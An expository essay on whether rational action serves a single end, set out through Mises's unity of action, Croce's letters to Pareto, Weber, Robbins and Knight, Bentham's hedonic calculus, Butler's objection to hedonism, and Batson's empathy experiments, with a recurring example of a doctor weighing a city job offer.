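# Whether rational action has a single end, and how moral and other non-economic motives fit

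## What it means for action to have one end

Theorists of rational action try to explain what a person's choices have in common when the person acts for reasons. Defenders of one long-standing view hold that all such choices serve a single end, which they have usually called pleasure, satisfaction or utility. Others hold that a rational person can pursue several ends that have no common measure. The dispute exists in both philosophy and economics, and it affects how each treats motives such as duty or honour, which do not look like attempts to gain anything.

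A doctor has run a practice in a small town for eleven years, and a private clinic in the city offers her a job at one and a half times her present income. The money matters to her because she has a mortgage and two children. The clinic's hours are also shorter, and she would never again have to get up at three in the morning for a call. But many of her patients are old and have no other doctor within reach, and she thinks she owes it to them to stay. She is also fond of the nurse she has worked with since the practice opened. As a compromise, the clinic would let her work there two days a week and keep her practice open the other three. She thinks it over for a month and stays at her practice full time.

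Someone who remarks that the doctor's choice "had one end" might mean any of three things.

The remark might express the unity of action, the claim that economic and non-economic conduct are the same kind of action and follow the same principles. Whether the doctor is considering the salary or her patients, she is choosing between options that she cannot have together. The claim does not specify what she is trying to achieve.

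The remark might instead mean that she has a single substantive end, so that she seeks everything else for the sake of one identifiable thing. If that thing is pleasure, she stays because she expects staying to be more pleasant than leaving, perhaps because she would feel guilty in the city. Her duty to the patients then matters to her only because it affects how she feels.

Or the speaker might mean a formal single end, meaning that an observer can describe all her choices as maximising one quantity. The observer numbers the options so that she always takes the available option with the highest number. This describes the pattern in her choices but does not show what moves her.

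Writers do not always keep these apart. In *The Nature of Economic Activity*, a chapter of his book *Socialism*, the economist Ludwig von Mises wrote both that a theory of rational action must treat such action as unitary and that it has only one end, the greatest pleasure of the person acting. He used "pleasure" to cover everything people want. Elsewhere in the book, he added that conflict among ends places them all on one scale, which is close to the formal claim.

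### Ends, motives and preferences

An end is what an action aims at, and a means is whatever a person does or uses to reach it. If the doctor took the clinic job, the job would be a means to a higher salary, and the salary a means to paying off the mortgage. The chain stops at a final end, which she wants only for its own sake. Her children's security may be one. She can also want something both as an end and as a means. For example, she values the nurse's company for itself and because it makes the working day easier.

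A motive is what moves a person to act. An economic motive, in the narrow sense, is the wish for money or marketable goods, so the doctor has one economic motive and three non-economic ones (duty, friendship and the wish for an easier life). It is not always obvious which end goes with which motive. When the doctor acts from the wish for money, her end is clearly money, but when she acts from duty, her end may be some further result, such as healthier patients, or nothing beyond doing what she owes them.

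A preference is a ranking of one option above another for purposes of choice. The doctor ranks her options (staying, the compromise, leaving), and her motives are her grounds for the ranking. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Mistakes about Preferences in the Social Sciences* (2011) that preferences in economics are comparisons "with respect to everything relevant to value or choice", and should not be equated with judgements of one's own expected benefit. On his account, the doctor can consistently prefer to stay and believe that she would be better off in the city. Some economists mean less by the word. In revealed preference theory, a preference is only a pattern in what a person chooses or would choose. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls that theory "completely untenable" and defends his own account, which is still disputed, against three critics.

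The next condition is that preferences be complete, meaning that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. The doctor's preferences are complete if she can compare all three of her options with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that completeness holds automatically if preferences are only choices, since a person who faces two options inevitably does something, but if preferences are judgements, she may not have formed one. In the entry's example, the options are two more people learning to read and two more people living to the age of sixty, and it is doubtful that everyone has, or ought to have, a settled view on how they compare.

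A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If the doctor prefers staying to the compromise, and the compromise to leaving, transitivity requires her to prefer staying to leaving.

A utility function assigns numbers to options in such a way that a preferred option always gets the higher number. In symbols, for any two options A and B,

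u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B,

and options between which she is indifferent get the same number. For the doctor, 3 for staying, 2 for the compromise and 1 for leaving will do. So will 100, 7 and 1, because only the order of the numbers carries information. It would be wrong to conclude from the 3 and the 1 that she wants to stay three times as much as she wants to leave. For a finite set of options, a function of this simple kind exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive, and theorists have built richer functions, which also measure the distances between options, from preferences among gambles.

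### Maximising a quantity without seeking one thing

Suppose that duty made the doctor prefer staying to the compromise, because under the compromise some patients would have had nobody to call two days a week. Friendship made her prefer the compromise to leaving, because three days a week with the nurse seemed to her better than none. Suppose also that she correctly expects to be poorer, more tired and less content overall in the town than in the city.

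Her preferences are complete and transitive, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 can represent them, and by staying she chooses the option with the highest number. The formal claim is therefore true of her, but the substantive claim is false, at least if the single end is supposed to be pleasure or contentment, because she knowingly chooses the option that offers less of it. No other single consideration decides every comparison either.

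A colleague with the same offer might care only about his own pleasure. Cities bore him, so he expects to enjoy staying most, the compromise less and leaving least. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent his preferences just as well. The two doctors therefore have the same utility function over these options, although only the colleague has a substantive single end.

Conversely, a person can have a substantive single end without a complete ranking. She might seek only pleasure and yet find two pleasures so different that she can neither prefer one nor call them equal. The unity of action is compatible with any of these cases, since a person can deliberate about money and duty in the same way while wanting several things for their own sake.

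Theorists disagree about what the utility numbers stand for. Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes formalists, for whom utility is only a convenient way to represent preferences, from psychological realists, for whom it corresponds to something in the mind, such as strength of desire. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, make a related distinction. Behaviourists treat preferences and beliefs as mere redescriptions of what people do, while mentalists, including Dietrich and List, treat them as real phenomena, on a par with the unobservable entities of physics.

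A psychological realist will take the doctor's 3 to describe something about her and not only her choices. Even on this view, the 3 is not something she wants. If it measures how strongly she wants to keep faith with her patients, then her end is to keep faith with them, and the strength of that desire is not a second end.

### Describing, advising and interpreting

Theorists also use claims about a single end in different ways. Buchak distinguishes a descriptive use (how people choose), a normative use (how they ought to choose), and an interpretive use (inferring from a person's conduct the beliefs and desires that would make sense of it). Evidence that matters a great deal for one use can be nearly irrelevant to another.

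For the descriptive use, the evidence is observation and experiment. Much of it concerns choices between gambles, and it tests a demanding version of the formal claim, on which people maximise expected utility (the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). A problem that the French economist Allais published in 1953 has two parts:

| | Option one | Option two |
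|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities to the three sums gives both of these options the higher expected utility. Within each choice, the two options share an 89% chance of the same result ($1 million in the first, nothing in the second), which cannot affect which option has the higher expected utility. Without that shared part, the two choices are identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that 17 of the 29 subjects in a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky showed this pattern. The sample is small, but the entry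 cites other experiments from the period that confirmed the effect.

The result counts against expected utility as a description of those subjects, provided they cared only about the sums of money. It does not count against the weaker claim that they can rank the four gambles in a consistent order, and it does not directly test whether they were all seeking pleasure. To test that, a psychologist would need to know what people expect to feel and whether they would choose the same way without the feeling. The case of the two doctors suggests that a record of their choices would not show either.

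In the normative use, the results from the 17 subjects do not settle much, because a common way of choosing can still be a mistake. The relevant arguments are about whether a person who breaks a condition such as transitivity fails by her own standards, for instance by accepting a series of trades that leaves her worse off, and whether the condition has acceptable implications in particular cases. Buchak compares the conditions with logic, which we can use to judge whether a person's beliefs are consistent with one another without asking whether they fit the evidence. In the same way, a doctor's ranking could satisfy every condition and still be one that no decent doctor would have.

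The instruction to maximise utility also has two readings. On the narrower reading, the doctor's utilities are already fixed and she ought to act on them. On the wider reading, she ought only to have preferences that some utility function can represent. If she finds that her preferences run in a circle, she may then revise whichever she likes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* stresses that it must also be possible to break a norm. If an economist infers the doctor's preferences from whatever she does, almost anything she does will count as maximising her utility. The description may still be useful to the economist, but the doctor can't use it to decide what to do.

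The interpretive use treats consistency as a working assumption. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure how strongly people believe things by the bets they would accept, which requires assuming that their choices are consistent. Real people's choices sometimes aren't. On Buchak's account, the interpreter should look for the consistent set of preferences closest to the person's actual ones, and attribute to the person the beliefs and desires that go with that set. If the doctor wrote a letter of resignation after a bad night and tore it up at breakfast, an interpreter would not conclude that her loyalties had changed twice overnight. The relevant evidence is her conduct over the years, what she says about it, and whatever else is known of her psychology. The interpreter has difficulty when no consistent set of preferences comes close to fitting what she does.

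A psychologist who found that doctors regularly wrote such letters would want the model to include the lapse, since the psychologist's aim is to predict what doctors will do. It is therefore uncertain whether a single theory can serve every use. Buchak (2009), in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reviews a book by José Luis Bermúdez on that question.

Interpreters can also redescribe the options, which can make their task too easy. Buchak takes an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because Rome bores him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but they are not if staying at home rather than going to Rome and staying at home rather than mountaineering count as two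 different options. But an interpreter who may split options without limit can make anyone's conduct look consistent, and will learn very little about the person by doing so.

The same question could arise for the doctor, who might see the compromise as loyalty when the alternative is leaving and as desertion when the alternative is staying. Broome would count the compromise as two different options only if it is rational to have a preference between them. James Dreier would do so only if she actually has such a preference, and Philip Pettit only if the two differ in some property that she desires or wants to avoid. An interpreter who applies Broome's rule needs a view about what a doctor can reasonably care about. Applying the other two rules requires knowing what this particular doctor prefers or desires, which may not be clear from her choices alone.

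## The argument that rational action cannot be divided by motive

Mises argued for the unity of action in *Socialism*, first published in German in 1922. His main argument in the book is that a socialist state could not run an economy sensibly, because without market prices it could not work out what anything costs. To argue this he needed an account of economic activity, and he rejected the common one, that people act economically when they pursue money or goods and non-economically when they pursue anything else.

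### From the economic principle to a single end

According to Mises, economists began by studying coins and prices and only much later asked what makes an activity economic. Some pointed to the economic principle, the rule of satisfying the most urgent needs first and using as little as possible for each. But this rule applies to all rational action, so it cannot distinguish economic activity from the rest. A doctor follows it when she decides which patients to visit before dark, just as a shopkeeper does when he orders stock.

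Economists might instead have defined economic acts as those that supply people with material goods. Mises objected that material goods serve every sort of end. A parish buys timber for a church roof and a family buys flour for a wedding cake, so timber merchants and millers earn part of their income from purchases motivated by piety and affection.

Mises concluded that anyone who sorts acts by motive needs a "dual conception of action", which he thought irreconcilable with the unity of the will. A person who cannot have both bread and honour, faith and wealth, or love and money has to choose between them, and he held that in choosing she submits both "to one test". He therefore thought that conflict places all ends on one scale. Unlimited materials would not remove the conflict, because people would still have limited strength and lifetimes to divide among their needs.

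The last step of the argument is that all rational action has a single end. On this account, people act only because they are dissatisfied, so every act aims to remove a dissatisfaction. Mises called this aim pleasure, and elsewhere satisfaction or happiness. Because he used "pleasure" broadly enough to include moral and altruistic aims, he inferred that there was no longer any contrast between a noble ethics of duty and a vulgar ethics of pleasure.

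### Ranking, measuring and money

Mises denied that placing all ends on one scale makes it possible to do arithmetic with them. Judgements of value do not measure, he wrote; "they arrange, they grade". Two sacks of flour are worth more to a person than one, but not twice as much, and there is no unit for the difference. A ranking is enough for simple decisions. A man living alone can decide whether to hunt more or extend his fields because he can see each process from beginning to end.

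He could not decide in the same way whether to build a power station at a waterfall or to dig more coal and use it better. Both projects need steel, machines and labour, and nobody can rank all the other uses of these in his head. Market prices express every input and output in the same unit and reflect the valuations of everyone who buys and sells, which no single person could compare directly. They also provide a check, since a producer who cannot cover his costs at current prices learns that others can make better use of the same materials.

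Mises thought that a price is only an amount of money, not a measure of value, and what money will buy changes over time. Prices also exist only for things that people exchange. The calculation for the power station therefore leaves out the damage to the beauty of the waterfall, unless fewer tourists come and local property loses value. Mises insisted that whoever decides must still take the beauty into account. He said the same of health and honour, which he considered motives of rational action as much as the wish for goods.

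He thought this easy, because people value such things directly. He called them goods of the first order, like bread, whereas flour and ovens are goods of a higher order, valued only for what they help to produce. Suppose the calculation shows that coal would cost the district two million a year more than water power. Keeping the waterfall then costs two million a year, and a resident can decide, without putting a price on its beauty, whether he would rather have it or the other things that money would buy.

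This works well for one person who knows the facts. It works less well when a choice affects a moral good through a long chain of causes. Choosing coal also means accepting some lung disease among miners, and a person who values health directly still needs someone to estimate how much health is at stake. The residents of a district may also disagree. If some care about the beauty of the waterfall and others about cheap electricity, Mises's theory gives no way to settle the matter, because by his own account one person's valuations become comparable with another's only through exchange, and nobody exchanges the waterfall's beauty.

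Mises used the limits of money calculation to define a narrower concept, the "purely economic". This is the sphere in which people can calculate in money, and its aim is the greatest possible product measured in money. It is distinguished by its exact method rather than by any special motive or kind of good. Its extent varies from person to person, and is greater for a man who would sell his friend for gold than for one who values honour. Mises wanted to use the concept in politics. He thought a nation could be rational in fighting a war of religion if it knew all the facts and judged the end worth the sacrifice. But people had often recommended wars and tariffs as "good business", and he thought the political debates of the previous century would have been much clearer if people had kept the money calculation separate from their other reasons.

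### One kind of action, many ends

Economists do need a theory of choice that covers every motive, and Mises later gave a better reason for it than the unity of the will. In *Epistemological Problems of Economics* (1933), from which *The Mises Reader Unabridged* prints extracts, he pointed out that a theory of prices has to explain the prices people actually pay, which result from purchases of every kind. If churches buy more candles, the price of wax rises for everyone, whatever the churches' motive. Even mistaken beliefs about a good can affect its price. In *Human Action* (1949) he gives the example of mandrake, which had a price while people believed it could heal, a belief that doctors now regard as a fable.

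We can still distinguish the motives for a single decision. The doctor with the offer from the city clinic makes one decision, but she can say that the mortgage was a reason to leave and her patients were a reason to stay. An observer can list these reasons separately without assuming that she has two wills. Mises himself separates reasons in this way when he considers the money calculation for the power station alongside the beauty of the waterfall. He has good reason to deny that acts fall into two classes with separate principles, but a single act can have both economic and non-economic motives.

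His step to a single end is weaker still. Even if every act aims at removing some dissatisfaction, it does not follow that all acts aim at the same thing, just as every letter in a postbag can have an address without all the letters going to the same one. Critics have found a similar gap in Aristotle's argument for a highest good. The doctor is uneasy about both her patients and her mortgage, and by staying she relieves only her worry about the patients. Calling both worries "dissatisfaction" identifies nothing they share except that either could move her to act.

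A single scale does not imply a single end either, as the doctor's ranking of her three options showed. Mises's view of valuation also counts against the inference. If people valued things by measuring how much of some common ingredient each contained, one would expect a unit, and he says there is none. People can compare amounts of one thing without a unit, as they do when they call today's headache worse than yesterday's. But they can also rank things that share no such ingredient, so a ranking does not prove that there is one.

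Conflict by itself probably does not produce a scale of values either. It forces a person to choose, but she might choose bread on Monday and honour on Tuesday, or toss a coin. In *Human Action*, Mises removes this problem by definition. He writes that a scale of values has no existence apart from what the person actually does, so every action agrees with it perfectly. On this definition, her different choice on Tuesday means that her scale has changed.

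### The charge that satisfaction is an empty end

If "satisfaction" covers whatever a person pursues, seeking it does not seem to explain why she pursues one thing and not another, and it is just as hard to describe anyone who does not seek it. *The Mises Reader Unabridged* includes Mises's example of a man who walks from A to B by a longer route than he needs to. He may prefer the shade, want to pass through some third place, or simply like the longer way. Mises infers that this mattered more to him at that moment than the distance, so for him the route was not a detour. Mises writes that action is by definition always rational, and he treats harder cases similarly. In his view, an idle man has chosen to be idle, and a neurotic whose behaviour looks senseless is aiming at something. A man in a rage overrates his goal and underrates what he must give up for it, but he is still weighing the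 two.

Mises did not deny that the claim is empty in this way. In *Human Action* he calls it "tautological" to say that man's only aim is happiness, and he uses "happiness" in a "purely formal sense" that implies nothing about where anyone will find it. His general theory of action, which he called praxeology, deals with the means people choose and takes their final ends as given. He left the mental events that lead to an act to psychology. Evidence that people often act without expecting any pleasure would therefore not refute him.

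That protects the claim from refutation but leaves open what use the claim has. The economist Israel Kirzner offers an answer in *The Economic Point of View* (1960), a history of definitions of economics. Kirzner wrote his doctoral dissertation under Mises and defends him throughout the book. He argues that it is informative to say that action is rational, even though no experience could contradict it. Since people fit their means to whatever ends they have at the time, a theorist who knows their ends can work out what they will do. In his example, an accident puts one of a city's several means of transport out of service, and an observer can predict that the others will carry more passengers than usual.

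The prediction is good, but it depends on facts about these passengers. Many of them must want to travel badly enough to change their route, and they must still want to after the accident. Kirzner accepts this, since he holds that such theorems are valid only relative to ends that the economist takes from elsewhere and treats as constant. If most of the passengers had gone home instead, they too would have been seeking their greatest satisfaction. The observer also needs to assume that people adapt means to ends, which is part of the unity of action. He can assume this about people with many final ends as easily as about people with one, so assuming a single end does not improve the prediction.

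Mises also writes in *Human Action* that, strictly speaking, the end of any action is relief from a "felt uneasiness". If "felt" has its ordinary meaning, this is a psychological claim, and it may be false of someone who calmly keeps a promise and would not have been troubled by breaking it. If the uneasiness is only another name for the fact that the person acted, the claim avoids this objection but no longer supports what Mises concluded about ethics. The doctor and her pleasure-seeking colleague both seek satisfaction in the formal sense, but she still acts from duty and he for pleasure. The formal claim also does not settle whether people seek pleasure as a real feeling.

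### Croce's letters to Pareto

Two decades before *Socialism*, the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce defended a version of the unity of action that does not require a single scale, in two letters to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The letters, dated May and October 1900, appear in Croce's *Historical Materialism and the Economics of Karl Marx*. Croce agreed with Pareto that economics is about choice, but denied that economic choice is selfish. He argued that selfishness is the opposite of morality, whereas moral and immoral conduct both depend on economic action, since an honest man and a cheat equally need strength of character to carry out their intentions. He also denied that economic action is the pursuit of pleasure, because although a choice rightly made brings pleasure, people also feel pleasure without having chosen anything.

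Croce holds that a person can act well or badly in economic terms. An economic error is a failure of will, in which someone wants both this and that and so does not really want either. It differs from a technical error, such as that of a builder who rests heavy iron beams on a delicate wall because he does not know his materials. In Croce's example, a rich man who lives for momentary pleasures buys a bottle of Rhenish wine, drinks it and approves of what he has done. Another man, who has set all his money aside for purposes he prefers, gives in to the temptation and afterwards feels what Croce calls economic remorse. To show that this remorse need not be moral, Croce describes a villain without a conscience who means to murder a man for his money, holds back at the last moment out of fear or passing pity, and calls himself an imbecile.

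On this account, unlike Mises's, a person can fail to act as he should by his own standards. Kirzner, who counts Croce as a forerunner of Mises, tries to remove the difference. Drawing on later work by Tagliacozzo, he argues that the man who bought the wine erred only relative to his earlier plan. When tempted, the man adopted a new plan, and he acted correctly relative to that one. This argument is consistent, but it doesn't account for the remorse Croce was describing, because a man who had simply changed his mind would have no reason to feel any.

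Croce also rejected the scale of values. An economist might assign the numbers 10, 9 and 8 to three actions open to a man, who then takes the first. Croce held that the other two are things the man rejects, not smaller values for him. The man would take the second only if the first were unavailable, and Croce thought that actions belonging to different circumstances have no common measure. Pareto answered that the man need only imagine the different circumstances, not be in all of them at once. Croce replied that he could imagine a lion with a donkey's head, but not one lion standing in two places at once.

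Pareto has the stronger argument here. The doctor can ask herself what she would do if the clinic let her divide her week, then what she would do if it did not, and remember both answers. Croce's argument does establish a smaller point, which is a problem for Mises. When the doctor stays, she shows that she prefers staying to both the compromise and leaving, but not how she ranks the compromise against leaving. If a scale of values exists only in action, as Mises held, then a single act determines only which option ranks first.

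Pareto's broader answer was that a science isolates one part of a concrete event and studies it by itself. He proposed to confine pure economics to choices among things that people can measure. Croce asked how Pareto knew which part to isolate. He could not see why an action's nature should depend on whether it concerned a sack of potatoes or "an exchange of protestations of affection". Pareto replied in 1901 that he did not claim to know the nature of the thing. He said that people make classifications and can judge them only by their purpose in making them.

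If Pareto is right, an economist can set duty and affection aside when studying prices without believing that people who act from duty have a second kind of will. The economist only has to show that leaving these motives out is useful, and it may be more useful for studying the market in potatoes than the market in nursing.

### Weber, Wicksteed and Robbins

Mises wanted to abolish the distinction that the sociologist Max Weber drew between types of action. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Weber described four. In instrumentally rational action, a person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another. In value-rational action, she does something because she believes it right or fitting in itself, whatever its chances of success. The other two are action from emotion and action from habit. Weber meant these as ideal types, simplified models for comparison with real conduct, which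 usually mixes them. According to Kirzner, Weber's conception of economics includes only one of the four, the model of a coldly calculating person.

Mises called Weber's distinction the last attempt of its kind and thought it bound to fail, because a person who serves honour or piety chooses means to an end like anyone else. But Weber classed such conduct as a kind of rational action, and added that it seems irrational to someone who judges by consequences. His distinction concerns how people deliberate. A captain who has resolved never to abandon his ship ignores his chances of survival rather than weighing them against the honour of staying. A theorist could still rank staying first among the captain's options, but the ranking would not show that he had ignored his chances.

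Weber also mentioned people who take their conflicting ends as given wants and rank them on a single scale of urgency. He treated this as one way to handle a conflict, and allowed that a person might decide by her values instead. Mises made the single scale part of the concept of action, whereas for Weber it describes how some people deliberate some of the time.

The English economist Philip Wicksteed argued for the unity of action in terms close to Mises's. In a passage that Kirzner quotes, he sought to explain commercial conduct by the principles of selection that it shares with the pursuit of pleasure, learning or a political ideal. Wicksteed thought that people in business need not be selfish. In *The Common Sense of Political Economy* (1910), he pointed out that a trustee may drive a hard bargain entirely for the benefit of others, disregarding only the interests of the person he is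 bargaining with.

Lionel Robbins, in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), defined economics as the study of conduct as a relationship between ends and scarce means that have alternative uses. This definition depends on there being several ends. Someone with only one end has the technical problem of finding the best means to it, whereas an economic problem arises when the same hour or money could serve either of two ends. Robbins also described the economic motive as a desire for the power to achieve ends not yet specified, which would explain why people with very different final ends all want money.

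Kirzner reports the American economist Frank Knight's objection that this plurality is only apparent. To distribute means among ends by their importance, a person has to compare the results of every use. Knight thought this required the results to be comparable in quantity. In that case, he argued, "there is really only one end", and economics too becomes a technique, one for producing satisfaction. Kirzner finds it hard to save Robbins's distinction from this objection.

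Mises's account of value suggests a reply to Knight. If people rank things without measuring them, they can prefer one to another without finding more of some third thing in it. A doctor deciding whether to spend a free hour with a patient or with her children needs a preference between the two, not a quantity that both would produce. A utility function can represent that preference without adding a further end. Knight would be right if she were comparing amounts of something real, such as the pleasure each option would give her. But whether people compare amounts of pleasure depends on what they feel and want, and economists cannot settle that by analysing the concept of choice.

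## Pleasure as the one thing sought

The doctor who stayed in her town and the colleague who finds cities boring have different final ends only if a person can ultimately want something besides her own pleasure. Psychological hedonists deny this. They hold that people ultimately aim only to gain pleasure and avoid pain for themselves, and that they want everything else as a means to this, as the doctor wants her patients' health. Psychological egoists make the broader claim that a person's ultimate aim is always some benefit to herself, which could be wealth or safety rather than a feeling. Both claims are about what motivates people, whereas ethical hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good. Someone could accept ethical hedonism while believing that people often pursue other things.

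The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* states the psychological claim by distinguishing basic from non-basic desires. A desire is basic if the person has it regardless of what else they think its object might bring about. A hedonist can accept that the doctor strongly wants her patients to be healthy, as long as she wants this only because she thinks their health will bring her pleasure or spare her pain. "Pleasure" also has to mean something narrower here than it did for Mises, who used it for whatever a person wants.

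### Bentham's calculation

In "The Principle of Utility", a chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called pain and pleasure the "two sovereign masters" of mankind and said that they determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. In a later chapter, he explained how to measure them. The value of a pleasure to a person, taken by itself, depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Bentham added fecundity, the chance that the pleasure will lead to more pleasure, and purity, the chance that it will not lead to pain. The seventh dimension, extent, is the number of people affected, which matters to a legislator but is not part of a claim about what one person seeks for herself.

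Suppose the doctor has a free Saturday evening, and can either go to a concert in the city or have dinner with the nurse.

| | Concert | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Certainty | 90% | 100% |
| Intensity | 6 | 3 |
| Product of these | 10.8 | 9 |
| Later effects | −3 (a tired Sunday) | +1 (a more cheerful Monday) |
| Total | 7.8 | 10 |

On these figures she should have dinner with the nurse. Nearness makes no difference, because both events are on the same evening. If the concert were a month away, she would also have to decide how much to discount its pleasure for the delay. In his chapter, Bentham tells the reader to add up the pleasures and subtract the pains, but he gives no rule for combining intensity with duration and certainty, so even multiplying them is an assumption.

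The doctor can take the durations from a clock, and the concert hall's records might show that singers cancel one concert in ten. But she has to invent the 6, the 3, and the figures for Sunday and Monday. If she had given the concert an 8, its total would have been 11.4 and she would have gone to the city. Any figure above about 7.2 would have reversed the result, and she has no way to find out whether 6 or 8 is right.

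Bentham did not expect anyone to follow the whole procedure before every decision. He thought people already did something like it, and gave the example of land. The value of an estate depends on how long the owner will have it, how certain he is of getting it, and how soon he will get it. But Bentham admitted that the intensity of the pleasures "is never thought of", because it depends on how each owner will use the land. His example therefore supports him only on duration, certainty and nearness, which people can measure with a calendar or a record of past events, but which do not give an amount of pleasure without intensity.

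In *The theory of political economy*, first published in 1871, the economist William Stanley Jevons used Bentham's first four dimensions to treat pleasure and pain as quantities.

Pleasures can be compared without a unit, so the lack of one does not refute psychological hedonism. But without a unit, a hedonist cannot prove by calculation that a person chose the greater pleasure, and would have to infer how intense each pleasure was from the person's choice.

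### Butler's stone

The usual argument for hedonism is that people are pleased when they get what they want, so pleasure must be what they wanted. The premise is roughly true, but the conclusion does not follow. Someone who walks to work every day wears down her shoes, but that is not why she walks. A second argument is that hedonism is simpler than its rivals because it explains all motivation by one principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that anyone with enough ingenuity could trace every act to survival or self-improvement instead, and claim the same simplicity.

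Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, published a more ambitious objection in his sermons of 1726. He argued that eating food pleases us, while swallowing a stone does not, because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of eating therefore depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. Butler thought the same of the desires for esteem and knowledge, and David Hume later added the desires for fame, revenge and other people's happiness.

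Many philosophers believed that Butler had refuted hedonism. Sober (1992) argued that he had not, because Butler's premises concern what people want, whereas hedonism concerns why they want it. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made the same reply in their book *Unto Others* (1998), which the teaching handout *Altruism and hedonism* (2021) summarises. A hedonist can say that a person wants pleasure, believes that food will provide it, and therefore wants food. Her desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating, as Butler said it must, but she still wants food only as a means to pleasure.

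Butler's premise is also too strong, because people enjoy things they had not wanted beforehand, such as the scent of a lime tree on an unfamiliar street. His argument still refutes the crude view that every desire, basic or not, is directly a desire for pleasure. The philosopher John Tilley, in *Butler's Stone* (2018), rejects two possible answers to Sober and instead uses Butler's argument to block a popular inference to the conclusion that people intrinsically desire only pleasure. If pleasure can come from satisfying a desire for something else, the fact that an act pleased someone is poor evidence that she did it for the pleasure.

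Sober's reply depends on distinguishing two explanations of why someone wants something, which are how the desire arose and what purpose it serves. A girl may come to love sailing because her first trips were fun. At forty she may want to sail without any thought of how it will feel, and may keep wanting to through a cold, wet season that she does not enjoy. Pleasure then explains how she acquired the desire, but sailing has become a final end. A hedonist who claims only that people acquire their desires through pleasure has to accept that they can have many final ends.

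### Higher pleasures and the paradox of hedonism

John Stuart Mill, who accepted much of Bentham's theory, argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. One pleasure is higher than another if people who know both would not give it up for any amount of the other. This is hard to reconcile with Bentham's method of adding up pleasures. Suppose an hour of poetry is worth 100 to someone and an hour of cards is worth 1. If the values add up, 101 hours of cards are worth more than the hour of poetry. As long as an hour of cards is worth something, however little, enough hours will be worth more than the poetry. Someone who would not give up the poetry for any number of hours of cards is therefore not adding up pleasures in this way.

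A hedonist could reply that each further hour of cards adds less pleasure than the one before, so the total never reaches 100. That keeps the single scale, but poetry then wins because it offers more pleasure, and quality has no separate role. Alternatively, he could rank pleasures by kind first and compare amounts only within a kind, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. This gives a consistent ranking, but something other than the amount of pleasure now decides between poetry and cards. Mill appealed to people's sense of dignity, which looks like something they care about besides pleasure.

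Pleasures may also have too little in common to be a single end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of a man on a beach who enjoys the smell of the salt air and the warmth of the sun. Feldman finds that the two sensations feel nothing alike. Some defenders of hedonism answer that the sensations differ but the same pleasantness accompanies both. Others give up the idea of a common feeling and define pleasure by the person's attitude. Chris Heathwood, for example, holds that to take pleasure in something is to want it and believe that one has it. His definition covers both the smell and the warmth, but under it, saying that people want pleasure comes close to saying that they want to get what they want.

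Mill also thought that we can find out which of two pleasures is more intense only by asking people who have felt both. He may be right, but if we determine which pleasure is greater by asking which one people prefer, we cannot also use people's preference for greater pleasures as evidence for hedonism.

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the impulse towards pleasure, "if too predominant, defeats its own aim". He called this practical difficulty the fundamental paradox of hedonism. Someone may enter a race only for the excitement, but she will not feel much excitement unless she wants to win during the race. Scholars and people who care for others get most of their enjoyment from attending to their work, and they enjoy it less if they keep checking how much they are enjoying themselves.

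The paradox of hedonism does not show that people have any aim besides pleasure, since someone could pursue pleasure all her life and get little of it. But it creates a problem for a hedonist who pursues pleasure well. He has to acquire interests that hold his attention regardless of what he will feel. If he drops an interest as soon as it stops giving him pleasure, he probably never had it in the way Sidgwick's advice requires. If he keeps it anyway, he has acquired a second final end, even though he took up the interest for the sake of pleasure.

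### Helping someone who is receiving shocks

Psychologists have tried to find out by experiment whether people have aims other than pleasure, a question that arguments about the concept of desire do not settle. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson presents egoism as the orthodox view in Western thought. He instead hypothesizes that empathic concern, a feeling such as sympathy for someone in need, produces a desire to help that person for her own sake.

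People who watch someone suffer usually feel bad themselves, and they can stop feeling bad either by helping or by leaving. If they help only to relieve their own distress, they should help less when leaving is easy. If they want the other person to be better off, leaving achieves nothing. Batson and his colleagues tested this in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). In the first experiment, 44 female students watched another student, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks, and then had the chance to take the remaining shocks for her. The experimenters raised or lowered empathy by telling each student that Elaine's values and interests were like or unlike her own. Half the students would have to watch all ten shock trials if they did not help, and the other half only the first two. The numbers who agreed to take Elaine's place were:

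| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| High empathy | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The students with low empathy behaved as though they mainly wanted to stop watching, while those with high empathy helped whether or not leaving was easy. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop among the high-empathy students, but the difference between 2 and 10 when leaving was easy is large. A 1983 follow-up from the same laboratory used participants' own reports of their emotions. According to a psychology textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, participants who felt mainly distress were more likely to help than those who felt mainly empathy when they would otherwise have to watch every trial. That fits Batson's claim that distress and empathy are different motives, but it also shows that the selfish motive can produce just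 as much help.

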